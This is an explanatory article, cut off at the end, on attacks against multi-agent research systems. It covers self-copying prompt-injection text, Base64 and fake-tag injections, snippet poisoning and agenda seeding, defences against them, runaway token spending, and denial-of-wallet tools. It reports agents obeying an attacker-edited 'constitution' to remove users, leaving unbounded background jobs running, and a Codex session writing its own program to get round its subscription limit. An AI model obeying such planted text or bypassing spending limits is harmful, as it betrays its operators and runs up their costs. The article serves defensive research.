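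Cai and colleagues reproduced these weaknesses with models from five more companies, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex, and concluded that the fault lies in the framework. Their conclusion is convincing for the copying, which happens whichever model the agents use. Whether a subagent obeys the copied text still depends on the model, and the paper gives no success rates. The researchers also gave the main agent its "popcorn" rule themselves, so the demonstration shows how a rule spreads once an agent has accepted it, but not how often a web page could get an agent to accept one.

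Agent Zero and Hermes, two other open-source frameworks, start each subagent with instructions for its role instead of the parent's full history, so only what the parent includes can spread to the subagent. Cai and colleagues regard this limit as a side effect of having fewer features, since neither framework enforces a rule about what a subagent may inherit.

They propose dividing the parent's memory into labelled segments and copying only those that a subagent's role permits. A shared log would list segments the parent has withdrawn, and a subagent would check it before acting. A separate registry would fix each subagent's tools when the parent creates that subagent. The labels are the weak point because they describe how sensitive a segment is. In the glue example, the hostile text would be among the research findings, which are not sensitive and which the operator agent needs for its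 comparison. A label would have to record that the text came from the web.

### Text that copies itself

When agents exchange only summaries, a hostile instruction disappears as soon as one agent leaves it out. *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) describes an attack that avoids this by also instructing each agent to repeat the text in full to the next, much as a computer virus copies itself.

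Their text had four parts: a command to ignore earlier instructions, tasks for particular agents, a space for collecting data, and an order to copy everything. Their example of data theft involves three agents, none of which could carry it out alone. The first reads an infected web page and passes the text on. The second, which has access to a database, adds private records to it. The third, which can write code, writes a program that sends the records to the attacker.

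Lee and Tiwari tested this on simulated chains of agents using GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Copying mattered most when each agent saw only part of the earlier messages, because text that did not copy itself then rarely got past the second agent. It mattered less when all agents shared the complete history. For data theft in longer chains, text without the copying order did slightly better, probably because copying gave each agent one more step to get wrong. Limiting how much agents could see of one another's messages reduced the success of self-copying text by about 20%.

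GPT-4o, the more capable model, was not clearly safer than GPT-3.5 Turbo. When an attack on GPT-4o failed, it was usually because the model had ignored the hostile text. GPT-3.5 Turbo seldom ignored the text but often made mistakes in copying it or carrying out its instructions. When GPT-4o accepted the text, it followed the instructions more accurately.

In a second experiment, up to 50 agents in a simulated town talked in random pairs. The researchers infected one agent by overriding its instructions directly. The infecting text reached all ten agents in the smallest town after an average of 4.7 rounds, and all 50 in the largest after about 11. The number of infected agents could at most double each round, so reaching ten would take at least four rounds and reaching 50 at least six. Each agent recalled only three memories at a time, chosen partly by how important a model had rated them.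 The text was written to manipulate its own rating, and without this the infection soon died out.

Lee and Tiwari suggested marking every message from an agent so that the receiver does not mistake it for the user's. They report that marking gave good protection when combined with other defences, but was not enough by itself. Ye and colleagues later found that a message's style can outweigh its tag, which may explain why.

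A more recent test suggests that some agents now recognise such texts. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave OpenClaw agents email accounts, access to a chat server and control of their own virtual machines, and invited 20 researchers to try to break them over two weeks. The agents used Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

One researcher tried to get an agent to post a fake system announcement on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Instructions encoded in Base64 told any agent that read the post to email its identifier to an outsider and spread a false warning that a server was about to lose its data. The agent decoded the instructions, recognised them as an attempt to steal data and refused to post them. It also refused when the researcher put similar instructions in an image, and rejected more than 14 attempts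 to claim special authority with fake system tags.

Shapira and colleagues caution that a few failed attempts do not show that an attack is impossible. Several researchers had failed to impersonate an agent's owner before one succeeded. Because of the refusal, no other agent received the announcement, so the test covered only the first step.

A slower approach worked on another agent, Ash, which used Kimi K2.5. A researcher who was not its owner persuaded Ash to write a "constitution" with him for the chat server and to save a link to it in its memory. The document was on a public site where the researcher could edit it at any time. He later added a list of banned users and "holidays" on which agents were to behave in particular ways. Ash then tried to persuade other agents to shut down, and it removed people from the server. When other agents asked about the constitution, Ash sent them the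 link and explained the document, although nobody had told it to. A filter checking Ash's messages for copied instructions would have found only the link.

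## Sabotaged research reports: agenda seeding and edited forum pages

The attacks on orchestrators relied on an instruction hidden in a page or ticket. An attacker who only wants the system to reach a wrong conclusion doesn't need one, because a research agent draws its conclusions from what it reads. If the furniture maker's research agent repeats a supplier's false claim from a woodworking forum, the operator agent may send the finance director a comparison that recommends the wrong glue, and might buy that glue if it could also place orders.

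The operator agent receives half a page of findings instead of the forum thread, so it is less likely than the research agent to notice that the claim came from an anonymous post. Luo and colleagues point out that a system can fix its sequence of actions before it reads any web page. This protects actions such as sending a report, but not the direction of the research, which must depend on what the agent reads.

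### Thirteen words on a forum page

In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) studied an attack they call Web Agent Retrieval Poisoning (WARP). The attacker adds text to a page that research agents already find often, which avoids having to get a new page into the search results.

The researchers put 176 questions on 11 topics, such as antivirus software and brunch, to three open-source research tools: STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. All three used GPT-4o mini. Between 17% and 23% of the pages the tools retrieved came from sites where users write the content, mostly Reddit, and the tools repeatedly retrieved some of the same pages. OmniThink retrieved one YouTube video for 11 different questions comparing products.

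For each tool and topic, the researchers picked the user-written page that the tool retrieved most often. They wrote a promotion of about 13 words for an invented product or business. Their software intercepted the search results and added the promotion to the page's snippet, the short extract that a search engine shows with each result. They did not post the promotion online. In one example, Co-STORM's report recommended Sol Azteca, a restaurant near Austin that does not exist, and cited the Reddit thread whose snippet the researchers had altered.

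| Tool | Altered snippet reached the tool | Report cited the page | Report named the invented product | Named it, if the snippet reached the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 61% | 61% | 31% | 51% |
| STORM | 76% | 55% | 37% | 49% |
| OmniThink | 57% | 34% | 22% | 38% |

Across all runs, 22% to 37% of reports named the product. In the last column, which covers only the runs in which the altered snippet reached the tool, the range is 38% to 51%. The paper's abstract gives the same range, but as the share of reports that cited the attacker's text, and Luo and colleagues repeat this. Search Engine Land's *A 13-word edit can steer what deep-research AI agents recommend* describes the range correctly.

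Success also depended on the topic. When the snippet reached the tool, 45% to 100% of reports named an invented roadside assistance service, but at most 30% named an invented cryptocurrency. Zhang and colleagues suspect that models are more sceptical of unknown cryptocurrencies.

The edit was only thirteen words long, but that is about half of a typical snippet. The tools relied on snippets because Reddit blocks them from fetching its threads, and a real attacker would have to get the comment into the snippet that the search engine displays. The researchers also tested complete threads, adding about 130 words to the end of up to three threads per topic. This text made up less than 4% of what the tools retrieved. When an altered thread reached the tool, 30% to 53% of reports still named the product.

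The set-up gave the attacker an advantage because the researchers chose target pages from the tools' own searches on the same questions. An outsider would have to find likely pages by running similar searches, and the results might not transfer well between tools. Of the 181 user-written pages that recurred in Co-STORM or STORM, only 37 recurred in both.

Zhang and colleagues analysed the deep research products of OpenAI and Google but did not attack them, because an attack would have meant publishing false claims on the live web. About 12% of the citations in Google's reports pointed to user-written pages, compared with three of the 748 citations in OpenAI's. These counts exclude pages that the products read but did not cite.

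Blocking all user-written pages stops this attack, but it also removes honest accounts of how products perform. With this block, Co-STORM used 10.2 pages per question instead of 12.5, and its average quality rating went from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. The researchers warn that the rating mostly reflects how well the model writes. They also tried a standard filter that looks for text to which a language model assigns low probability. The planted text was more fluent than ordinary comments, so the filter would have removed the ordinary comments instead.

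### An invented quality measure

Luo and colleagues tested an attack they call agenda seeding, which changes the criteria for comparing products. A claim that one product is the best conflicts with every review that says otherwise, and changing the criteria avoids this conflict.

For example, a glue supplier could publish a buying guide that recommends the same brands as everyone else. In the guide, the supplier also claims that most reviews overlook a "Seasonal Creep Index", which supposedly predicts how long joints last, but doesn't mention its own glue. On two other sites, the supplier publishes a laboratory report and a technical explainer in which its glue scores far better on this index than rival glues. The research agent reads the guide, notes the index as an open question and searches for it. Because the supplier invented the term, the search leads to the supplier's pages.

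The researchers tested this in an offline sandbox with 20 categories of consumer product, including robot vacuums and portable power stations. They invented five models for each category so that the agent could not rely on its training. In each category, one model led on three of four standard criteria and was the correct recommendation, while the attacker promoted the third-best. Each category had 18 ordinary pages, or six in a sparse version that imitated a topic with little coverage. Each search returned four pages.

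The agent wrote three queries, took notes on the results and proposed two or three follow-up queries. After three rounds of searching, it wrote a report with a ranking. The researchers used Qwen3.8-Flash, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Kimi-K3, all with thinking mode off. They ran the agent 3,520 times, including runs for the variants and defences.

They compared agenda seeding with two other attacks, each of which also used three pages on three new domains. One was generative engine optimisation (GEO), the practice of writing web content so that AI systems cite or recommend it. Its pages used an expert tone and statistics to present the attacker's product as the best overall. The other used the same pages with an added instruction that AI assistants should rank the product first. The table shows the results of 100 runs for each attack and level of coverage.

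| Attack | Attacker's product first, 18 ordinary pages | Attacker's product first, 6 ordinary pages | Correct product first, 18 ordinary pages | Correct product first, 6 ordinary pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GEO | 0% | 6% | 98% | 93% |
| GEO with an instruction | 5% | 1% | 94% | 98% |
| Agenda seeding | 16% | 28% | 80% | 64% |

The agent read and cited the promotional pages in almost every run, but usually sided with the larger number of pages that contradicted them. No ordinary page mentioned the invented measure, so none contradicted it. The agent searched for the measure in 72% of the runs with 18 ordinary pages and in 88% of those with six. At least 96% of the reports mentioned the measure.

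The three models differed in how much weight they gave the measure. DeepSeek's model mentioned it in every report, but put the attacker's product first in only 2.5% of runs with 18 ordinary pages and 7.5% of runs with six. Qwen's rates were 22.5% and 47.5%, and Kimi's was 30% in both versions.

The follow-up searches probably helped the attack, but it often worked without them. The agent found the laboratory report or the explainer in the first round, before it could have learned about the measure from the guide, in 40% of runs with 18 ordinary pages and 82% of runs with six. When the researchers allowed only one round of searching, the success rate for Qwen and DeepSeek fell from 12.5% to 6.2%, but this difference could be due to chance.

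### Four defences against agenda seeding

Luo and colleagues then tested four defences. The table combines the results for Qwen and DeepSeek, with 160 runs behind each percentage.

| Defence | Correct product first, no attack | Attacker's product first, agenda seeding | Attacker's product first, guides on two sites | Tokens per run, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 20.0% | 18.8% | 10,400 |
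| Injection detection | 100% | 20.0% | not tested | 17,600 |
| Anchoring to the original question | 100% | 20.0% | not tested | 10,300 |
| Verification prompt | 86.2% | 8.8% | 6.9% | 10,700 |
| Provenance tagging | 100% | 15.0% | 17.5% | 10,500 |

**Injection detection** used a model to check every new page for commands aimed at an AI. It caught every page that contained one, with no false positives on ordinary pages. But it missed all the agenda seeding pages, which contain no commands, and it increased token use by about 69%.

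**Anchoring** discards follow-up queries that stray too far from the user's question. The researchers measured this distance by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and set the limit so that 90% of normal follow-up queries would pass. This blocked only 39% of the searches for the invented measure, because a query about a glue index is close in meaning to a question about glue. Even when a search was blocked, the agent often already had the attacker's pages from the first round.

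Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) introduced the idea of anchoring in *FORGE*, but their version shows the model the original question again whenever it writes follow-up queries. They tested it against planted documents that build on one another's arguments to support a false narrative. They scored severity as the share of a report's claims that match the narrative, counting broad framing claims twice as much as simple facts. Over ten questions, anchoring reduced the score from 38.5% to 18.3%. Luo and colleagues did not test this version, so it might work better against agenda seeding than their cut-off did. But an invented measure fits the original question well, so repeating the question may not help much.

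Pan and colleagues also found that when an agent researched a topic in more depth, the planted narrative changed from obvious framing into what looked like plain facts. A privileged agent is least likely to question the narrative in that form.

**The verification prompt** told the agent to compare sources and be suspicious of measures that appeared only in a few sources or in promotional ones. It more than halved the attack's success rate, and in 20 runs with Kimi it reduced the rate from 30% to zero. But it also made the agent recommend nothing in 12.5% of runs without an attack and 22.5% of runs with one. Under attack, the agent also picked the correct product less often, in 66% of runs instead of 73%. When a system's operator agent can place orders, a missing recommendation is still better than a planted one, because the orchestrator can ask the purchasing manager to decide.

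**Provenance tagging**, the researchers' own proposal, tracks where an idea came from. The software checks whether a follow-up query depends on a named concept that only one site has mentioned so far. If so, it labels the new pages found through that query and tells the agent not to let them decide the conclusion. The researchers reason that a search for an invented term can only return pages that use it, so those pages do not confirm that the term matters.

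This defence prevented eight of the 32 successful attacks and did not reduce the number of correct answers when there was no attack. It took effect in only 21% of the agenda seeding runs. When the researchers replaced the technical explainer with a second guide on another domain, two sites mentioned the measure from the start, and tagging made almost no difference. The software also recognises only acronyms and capitalised phrases as concepts, so it would probably miss a measure described in ordinary words. In the furniture maker's system, the operator agent would see the label only if the research agent kept it in its summary.

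Checking citations does not solve the problem either, because the attacker's laboratory report does contain the figures that the agent attributes to it. According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, no current benchmark checks the whole chain from a claim to its citation, the cited passage and the source's reliability.

### When planted pages agree

Cross-checking works if the sources are independent. If three unrelated reviewers each have a 10% chance of making the same mistake, the chance that all three make it is 0.1%, but it is still 10% if one person wrote all three reviews. Invented products are especially hard to check, since nobody but the attacker has written about them.

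*Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how agents cope with planted web pages. Its benchmark, HAE-GEO, contains 72,039 real web pages and 154 invented brands of products such as sunscreen and children's shoes. The researchers wrote 770 pages promoting these brands in each of three styles. Pages in the simplest style just asserted that a brand was good. The second style put the same claim in plausible guides and reviews. The most elaborate style used several pages that seemed to confirm one another with ratings, certificates and customer feedback.

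Ten agents, each using a different model, answered 120 questions in each condition. A run counted as a failure if the agent came across an invented brand and then recommended it, even weakly. The average failure rate rose from 43% for bare assertions to 48% for guides and reviews and 51% for pages that agreed. For Claude Opus 4.8, it rose from 30% to 52%. Another model scored how well the agents recognised why the evidence was unreliable, and their average score fell from 1.02 to 0.33 on a scale of 0 to 2.

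The researchers then added a prompt warning the agents about unfamiliar brands and false corroboration. The failure rates fell to 29%, 36% and 39%, but the agents used about a quarter more tokens and gave less useful answers. Agents searched for and read independent evidence about the brand in 17% of runs, up from about 2%, whichever style the pages used.

Bi and colleagues infer that agents check just as often when planted pages agree, but change their minds less often afterwards, which they call the corroboration trap. The evidence that agents change their minds less often is thin. With the warning, an agent accepted a brand and then read independent evidence in only 23 runs. The agent dropped the brand in nine of 11 such runs with bare assertions and in two of three with pages that agreed. The evidence that agents rarely check is stronger, since even warned agents obtained no independent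 evidence in five runs out of six.

### How far the results carry over to the live web

Luo and colleagues say their experiment shows that agenda seeding is feasible but does not measure how often it would succeed against real systems. The biggest difference between the sandbox and real systems is probably how easily the attacker's pages reach the agent. In the sandbox, the agent read at least one of these pages in 99% or more of runs. If it read them in only one research task in 20, and nothing else changed, the success rates of 16% and 28% would fall to about 0.8% and 1.4%.

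Editing popular pages could raise that share, but only on topics where the same threads keep turning up. Zhang and colleagues also tried WARP on 460 more varied questions about medical supplements. The altered snippet reached Co-STORM in 21.5% of runs, and 10% of all reports named a compound that does not exist. Attackers can also publish new articles instead of editing existing pages. *GEOHunter* (2026), which maps a real GEO network, notes that operators can place articles on content platforms that AI search engines already trust.

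On a real forum, moderators may delete a planted comment before a search engine indexes it, and none of these studies measured how long such comments survive. After an early version of the WARP paper appeared, moderators of online communities about medical supplements reported similar attacks and changed their moderation practices.

The sandbox also made the agent's task easier, because all the ordinary pages were consistent with the true ranking. On the live web, other sellers promote their products too, so the majority of sources may not be right. However, a model may already know the leading brands in a real market, whereas it could not already know invented ones.

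Switching off the models' thinking mode may have made the attack look stronger. In HAE-GEO, with the warning prompt, turning on explicit reasoning cut the failure rate from 30% to 21% for Kimi-K3 and from 43% to 24% for Qwen3.8-27B. But those agents only had to doubt a brand, and reasoning might not help as much when agents have to doubt a measure.

Bi and colleagues describe some evidence from the live web. A televised consumer investigation in China in March 2026 invented a fitness tracker called Apollo-9 and published fake expert reviews, rankings and testimonials for it online. Several chatbots then listed it among their top recommendations. A success rate can't be estimated from one case, and a chatbot answering a shopping question may do much less research than a deep research agent. Luo and colleagues reviewed 34 studies and found none that had tested a complete attack of this kind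 on a commercial deep research product. They suggest that researchers and vendors run such tests together on a controlled copy of the web, where the false pages cannot mislead anyone else.

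## Runaway spending without an attacker: 63 recorded incidents

A system that divides research among several agents uses many tokens even when none of the pages it reads is malicious. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), an engineering account of Claude's Research feature, estimates that, compared with a chat, a single agent typically uses about four times as many tokens and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many.

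Much of this spending improves the results. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. A large bill therefore doesn't by itself indicate failure, and too low a limit will cut off useful research.

But some of Anthropic's early agents created 50 subagents for a simple query, searched endlessly for sources that did not exist, or kept going after they had found enough. When the orchestrator gave vague instructions about a semiconductor shortage, two subagents did the same work on current supply chains while a third studied the car industry's 2021 chip crisis. The orchestrator could not redirect subagents while they worked, so one long search could hold up the whole system.

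Anthropic responded by adding rules about effort to the agents' instructions. A simple question should get one agent making 3 to 10 tool calls, a comparison should get two to four subagents making 10 to 15 calls each, and complex research should get more than ten subagents. At ten calls each, 50 subagents would make 500 calls on a question that should get only one agent. Anthropic says the rules helped but doesn't report by how much. A model can also misapply or ignore the rules, since they are only instructions.

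### Overruns reported on GitHub

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed reports of agents overspending, all from GitHub, covering 21 open-source projects and dating from 2023 to April 2026. Another 47 entries document missing or faulty budget controls without a confirmed overrun: 28 gaps that developers acknowledged, 14 feature requests and five borderline cases. Khan sorted all 110 entries by mechanism, so the counts below include entries in which nobody reported a loss.

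Retry loops are the largest group, with 27 entries. The agent repeats a failed step, and every attempt costs money. Khan reproduced a case from LangGraph, a toolkit for building agents, in which the agent made eight calls and spent about half a cent. That amount is trivial, but nothing in such a loop stops the agent from continuing for hours.

A related loop in Claude Code cost one user $235 in four days. It involved compaction, in which the software replaces older parts of a conversation with a summary to free space in the context window. A user of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, reported a compaction loop in *Codex agent stuck in infinite read/search loop ("Context automatically compacted") on macOS*. After each compaction, the agent lost track of its work and read the same files again, which filled the window and triggered the next compaction.

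In 22 entries, the user or the software could not see the true cost. Four reports about Pydantic AI, another toolkit, describe usage figures that were missing or wrong. A budget counter that relies on such figures will allow too many calls. Khan simulated 1,000 sessions in which the provider reported only a fifth of the real usage. Every session exceeded its budget, by 138% on average. Correcting the counter against the real bill every three calls reduced the average excess to 23%, but this requires billing data while the agent is still running.

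Growing context accounts for 13 of the 63 incidents. In the toolkit Mastra, a second model observed the main agent's work, and a single call to it could reach 2 million tokens when the agent used many tools. At an assumed $3 per million tokens, that call would cost $6. Shortening the history would save money, but a developer of the toolkit smolagents rejected this because it "would introduce silent errors".

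Another 12 entries concern budget controls that are missing or work badly. OpenAI's agent toolkit can limit how many turns an agent takes. When asked how an agent could finish gracefully at the limit, a developer replied, "We don't have anything amazing here right now". A user could therefore pay for every turn and still get no usable answer.

Delegation to several subagents accounts for 11 entries. The usual fault in these entries is how the subagents share a budget, which Khan examined in a separate experiment.

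The remaining 25 entries involve storage, images and settings that the software silently ignored. In one LangChain report, the software passed an image to the model as Base64 text. The text came to 254,201 tokens, about 31 times the model's limit.

The largest reported loss was a single user's, at about $2,150 (€2,000). Khan does not explain the cause. Developers often fixed these faults quickly (within two days in the $235 case), but Khan found no case in which anyone had prevented the overrun before a user paid for it.

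### What the sample leaves open

The catalogue cannot be used to estimate how often agents overspend, because it leaves out the runs that went well. Khan selected popular projects that either had a budget setting or had already received a complaint about costs, then searched their reports for terms such as "runaway" and "infinite loop", which is an efficient way to find failures.

Khan also examined 20 popular agent projects chosen without using the search terms, to check whether those terms had created the pattern. Twelve had at least one possible case. That suggests the problem is widespread among projects, but it doesn't show how often runs fail within each project. Only one person classified these cases.

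The yearly totals have the same limitation. Khan found 18 entries from 2023, 25 from 2024 and 52 from 2025, but the number of agent projects and users also grew over that period.

The ranking of the mechanisms is uncertain too. A second rater sorted the 110 entries independently, and Cohen's kappa for the two raters was 0.44, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was good for hidden costs (0.78) and fairly good for images (0.65), but the other groups overlapped. For example, one user wanted to turn off retries after a timeout, but the software ignored the setting, so the incident counts as both a retry loop and an ignored setting. Another passage in the paper contradicts this account of a second rating, stating that nobody repeated the sorting by mechanism.

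The raters agreed much better (0.84) on whether an entry was a fixed fault, an unfixed fault, a developer's acknowledgement or a feature request. But these labels do not identify the 63 confirmed incidents, and Khan acknowledges that no single column in the published data does, so other researchers can recount the 110 entries more easily than the 63 incidents.

Closed products are missing from the sample because their developers do not track faults publicly. In *Agent enters infinite loop re-reading the exact same file range*, a user of the programming tool Cursor describes an agent that read the same lines dozens or hundreds of times until the user stopped it. This is one person's account, but it suggests that the loops also occur in closed products.

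### Two subagents and one budget

Suppose the furniture maker sets a $5 limit for a task, and the orchestrator sends two subagents to research suppliers. Each subagent checks a shared counter before making a $4 call.

1. Subagent A sees that $5 is left and starts its call.
2. While A waits for the answer, subagent B checks the counter. A has not recorded its cost yet, so B also sees $5 and starts its call.
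3. Both calls finish, and each subagent records $4.

The system has now spent $8 against a limit of $5, although each subagent checked the counter as instructed. Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on the timing of the two processes. With 50 subagents, the same fault could allow $200 of spending.

The fix is to deduct the $4 before the call and to put a lock around the check and the deduction, so that only one subagent at a time can perform them. Subagent B then sees $1 left and has to stop. The lock does not cover the call itself, so subagents whose calls fit within the budget can still work in parallel.

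Khan tested this with three subagents running at once on Claude Haiku 4.5. Each call cost 0.023 cents. The versions that made reservations set aside 0.031 cents per call to be safe.

| How the subagents shared the budget | Limit (thousandths of a cent) | Calls allowed | Average spending (thousandths of a cent) | Runs over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared counter without a lock | 60 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
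| Shared counter with a lock and reservations | 60 | 1 of 3 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Limit divided equally in advance | 60 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Limit divided equally in advance | 100 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |

Khan used a setting that makes the model's answers nearly identical each time, so the 30 runs are close to one run repeated. They demonstrate the fault but don't measure how often it occurs in practice. Khan also varied the limit and found that the unlocked counter failed only when the three calls together cost more than the limit, so a developer who tests with a generous budget wouldn't notice the missing lock.

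Two calls would have fitted within the limit of 60, but the safe versions allowed fewer. The locked counter allowed only one, because two reservations of 31 would have exceeded the limit. Dividing the limit among three subagents gave each 20, which was too little for any call.

Khan's own software is written in Rust, a programming language whose compiler can reject a program that uses the same budget twice. The unlocked version does not compile. A properly locked counter in Python, the language of most projects in the catalogue, kept to the limit just as well, so Rust's advantage here is that the programmer cannot forget the safeguard.

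### Checks before and after a call

A lock does not help if the software gets the price of a call only after the call ends. Suppose one agent has spent $4.90 of its $5 limit and then makes the 2-million-token call at $6. A check after the call will stop the next one, but the agent has already spent $10.90.

Monthly limits have the same weakness on a larger scale. Microsoft points out in a post on controlling agent costs that these limits act on a total known only after the overspending run has finished. They can protect the rest of the company's budget, but not that task's budget.

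Khan compared five existing controls on an agent stuck in a retry loop with a spending limit of two cents. Three counted steps and two checked the cost after each call. All five let the agent exceed the limit in all 30 runs. Counting steps was the least reliable because a step can cost almost any amount. In a separate test with a budget of about half a cent, a five-step limit let one system spend 14 times the budget, while checking the cost after each call allowed spending of 1.68 times the budget.

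These percentages are worse than they would be in normal use, because the limits were so small that one call could exceed them. With a $50 limit, one ordinary extra call would hardly matter. In the half-cent test, Khan's software stayed within the limit on the same model only because it blocked every call, so the agent did no work.

To refuse a call in time, the software has to estimate its highest possible cost:

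reservation = estimated input tokens × input price + maximum output tokens × output price

If the reservation fits within the remaining budget, the software deducts it, makes the call, and then returns any unused amount to the budget. As long as no call costs more than its reservation, total spending cannot exceed the limit.

For example, a call might have 100,000 input tokens at $3 per million and up to 10,000 output tokens at $15 per million. The software reserves $0.45, which is $0.30 for the input and $0.15 for the output. If the answer is only 2,000 tokens long, the call costs $0.33 and the software returns $0.12 to the budget.

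Khan's default method estimates the number of tokens from the length of the text and adds a safety margin. It reserved an average of 6.2 times the actual cost, with a median of 2.5 times. Asking the provider to count the tokens first reduced this to between 1.0 and 1.1 times, but added about one to two seconds to each call. A research agent that makes hundreds of calls could take several minutes longer as a result.

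These estimates are less reliable for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. The provider may charge for those tokens without showing them. Khan reports that a model can produce 5 to 50 times as many hidden tokens as visible ones, and that the maximum output setting does not limit them. If the 2,000-token answer above required 100,000 hidden tokens, they would add $1.50, and the call would cost $1.83, though only $0.45 had been reserved.

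Khan therefore recommends using the provider's separate limit on reasoning as the main control and adding a budget for the whole task. The software can then reserve enough for the longest reasoning the provider allows. But most calls will use much less, and Khan observed reservations of 12 to 40 times the actual cost on such tasks. A small budget could therefore block calls whose actual cost would have fit easily within it.

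### Conversations and background programs that do not end

A budget limit also does little against a cheap process that never stops. Shapira and colleagues became interested in loops during the *Agents of Chaos* study, after an owner saw two agents continually replying to each other and shut one down. A person had actually been prompting the agents every few messages, which even the owner could not easily tell apart from a runaway conversation.

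The researchers then tried to cause a loop using requests from someone who did not own the agents. This person asked the agent Ash to watch its files until nothing changed, and Ash stopped after about three minutes. In another attempt, they asked Ash to keep writing the time into a file and to monitor that file. Ash started two background programs with no stopping condition and reported that the setup was complete. When asked about doing the same for ten files, Ash listed wasted resources among the problems, but left the programs running and offered to build a larger version.

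The longest loop began when the person told Ash and another agent, Flux, to answer each other's messages and always add a question. They continued for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. Flux also scheduled a recurring job, with no end date, to check for new messages.

At $3 per million tokens, 60,000 tokens cost 18 cents, so no sensible spending limit would have stopped the conversation. If the figure leaves out earlier messages resent with each call, the true cost was higher, but probably still modest. A check for repeated actions could catch an agent that keeps reading the same file, but it might have missed this exchange because the agents moved on to new work and designed a coordination protocol. A limit on turns or running time would have ended the conversation. The researchers set up this loop deliberately, and someone who wanted to harm the owner could set up a more expensive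 one.

An agent may also spend money in a way that its limit does not cover. In July 2026, a user gave ten Codex sessions, all running on a subscription, a large collection of images and videos to analyse and told each one to keep working until its batch was complete. In *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, the user reports that one session reached the limit and then wrote its own program to continue through OpenAI's pay-per-use service, which cost $453 in a day. The user's instructions had prohibited the ChatGPT website but not the paid service. This is also a single user's account, but it describes a gap that a better budget counter would not close if the agent's program bypassed the counter. The designer would have to prevent the agent from reaching any paid service except through the software that enforces the limit.

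## Runaway spending caused by an attacker: denial-of-wallet tests

An attacker can deliberately cause the same loops and oversized inputs while spending almost nothing. The term "denial of wallet" comes from cloud computing, where customers pay each time they use a service. Such an attack on an AI agent exploits the agent's software, which resends old text with every call.

### Paying for one tool result many times

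Suppose the furniture maker's research agent calls a tool that returns 4,000 tokens of text. The software resends this text with every later call to the model, as it does with a web page, so the firm pays for it each time.

Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, give a formula for how the cost grows. Let P be the number of tokens in the first call, which contains the instructions, the tool descriptions and the user's request. Let T be the size of each tool result. The first call has P tokens of input, the second has P + T, the third has P + 2T, and call number N has P + (N − 1)T. Adding up all N calls gives:

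total input = N × P + N(N − 1)/2 × T

If P is 5,000 and T is 4,000, 50 calls use 250,000 + 4,900,000 = 5.15 million tokens, which cost $20.60 at $4 per million input tokens. A hundred calls use 20.3 million tokens and cost $81.20. Doubling the number of calls roughly quadruples the bill because the second term grows with the square of N. The hundredth call alone would contain 401,000 tokens, so if the model had a smaller context window, the software would have to shorten the history or stop earlier. The formula leaves out the model's own messages, which accumulate in the same way.

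One large result can do as much damage as many smaller ones. If the first tool call returned 100,000 tokens and the later results were negligible, the remaining 49 calls would resend a total of 4.9 million tokens, the same as in the 50-call example. If the same result arrived just before the last call, it would cost only 40 cents. An attacker therefore does the most damage by inserting text early and getting the agent to make many more calls afterwards.

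With prompt caching, the provider stores input it has already processed and charges less when the software sends it again. For one of its models, Mistral charges a tenth of the normal price for cached text. If this discount applied to all the repeated text in the example, 50 calls would cost $2.78 and 100 calls would cost $9.56, so doubling the number of calls would still more than triple the bill.

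In practice, caching may save much less. In 20 sessions with each of two providers, Zhang and colleagues found that caching reduced costs by 50.2% at Mistral but only 0.9% at Groq, where just 2% of the input qualified for the discount.

### A ratio of 14,293 and a bill of $3.40

In their main experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave the attacker control of a remote tool that the agent already used. This is a supply-chain attacker, level C6 on Luo and colleagues' scale. The attacker controlled only the text that the tool returned, and could not see the user's files or change the agent's software.

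A malicious tool can raise the bill in three ways:

- **Larger input:** the tool pads its answers with text that looks relevant.
- **Longer output:** the tool asks for detailed analyses or repeated summaries, and providers often charge more for output than for input.
- **More turns:** the tool gives the agent a reason to continue, such as another page of results or a second tool to consult.

Some versions of the attack also varied their behaviour over time to make it harder for monitoring software to notice them.

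The experiment consisted of 243 runs, including harmless ones for comparison, on six model families such as GPT-4o, Mistral Large and Llama 3.3. In the most extreme run, the total input was 14,293 times the input of the first call. Yet among the attacks whose price the researchers could calculate, the most expensive cost $3.40 and the average was 82 cents. The most expensive harmless run cost 2.5 cents.

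The ratio is so high partly because the first call was small, with a user request of only 2 to 10 tokens. If the whole first call contained 100 tokens, a ratio of 14,293 would mean about 1.4 million tokens, or $5.72 at $4 per million. The earlier example of 50 calls has a ratio of only 1,030 because its first call contains 5,000 tokens, but it costs $20.60. Harmless sessions also have high ratios, with medians between 24 and 55 for five of the six model families.

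A company therefore needs the cost per session and the number of sessions to estimate its possible loss. If the furniture maker ran 1,000 research tasks a month and all of them used the malicious tool, its monthly bill would be $820 at the average cost of an attacked session, compared with $14 at the average cost of a harmless one.

Most of the damage came from keeping the agent running. The simplest attack had a median ratio of 5,778 on GPT-4o but only 40 on Llama 3.3 70B, where all nine runs stopped within two turns. That was slightly below the ratio for Llama's harmless sessions. In a separate comparison of two other models, attacked and harmless sessions made the same four tool calls, and the simplest attack cost only 25% to 31% more. Session length varied widely between repeated runs of the same attack, so a company can't rely on the model to stop in time.

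### Malicious tools in a simulator and in a working agent

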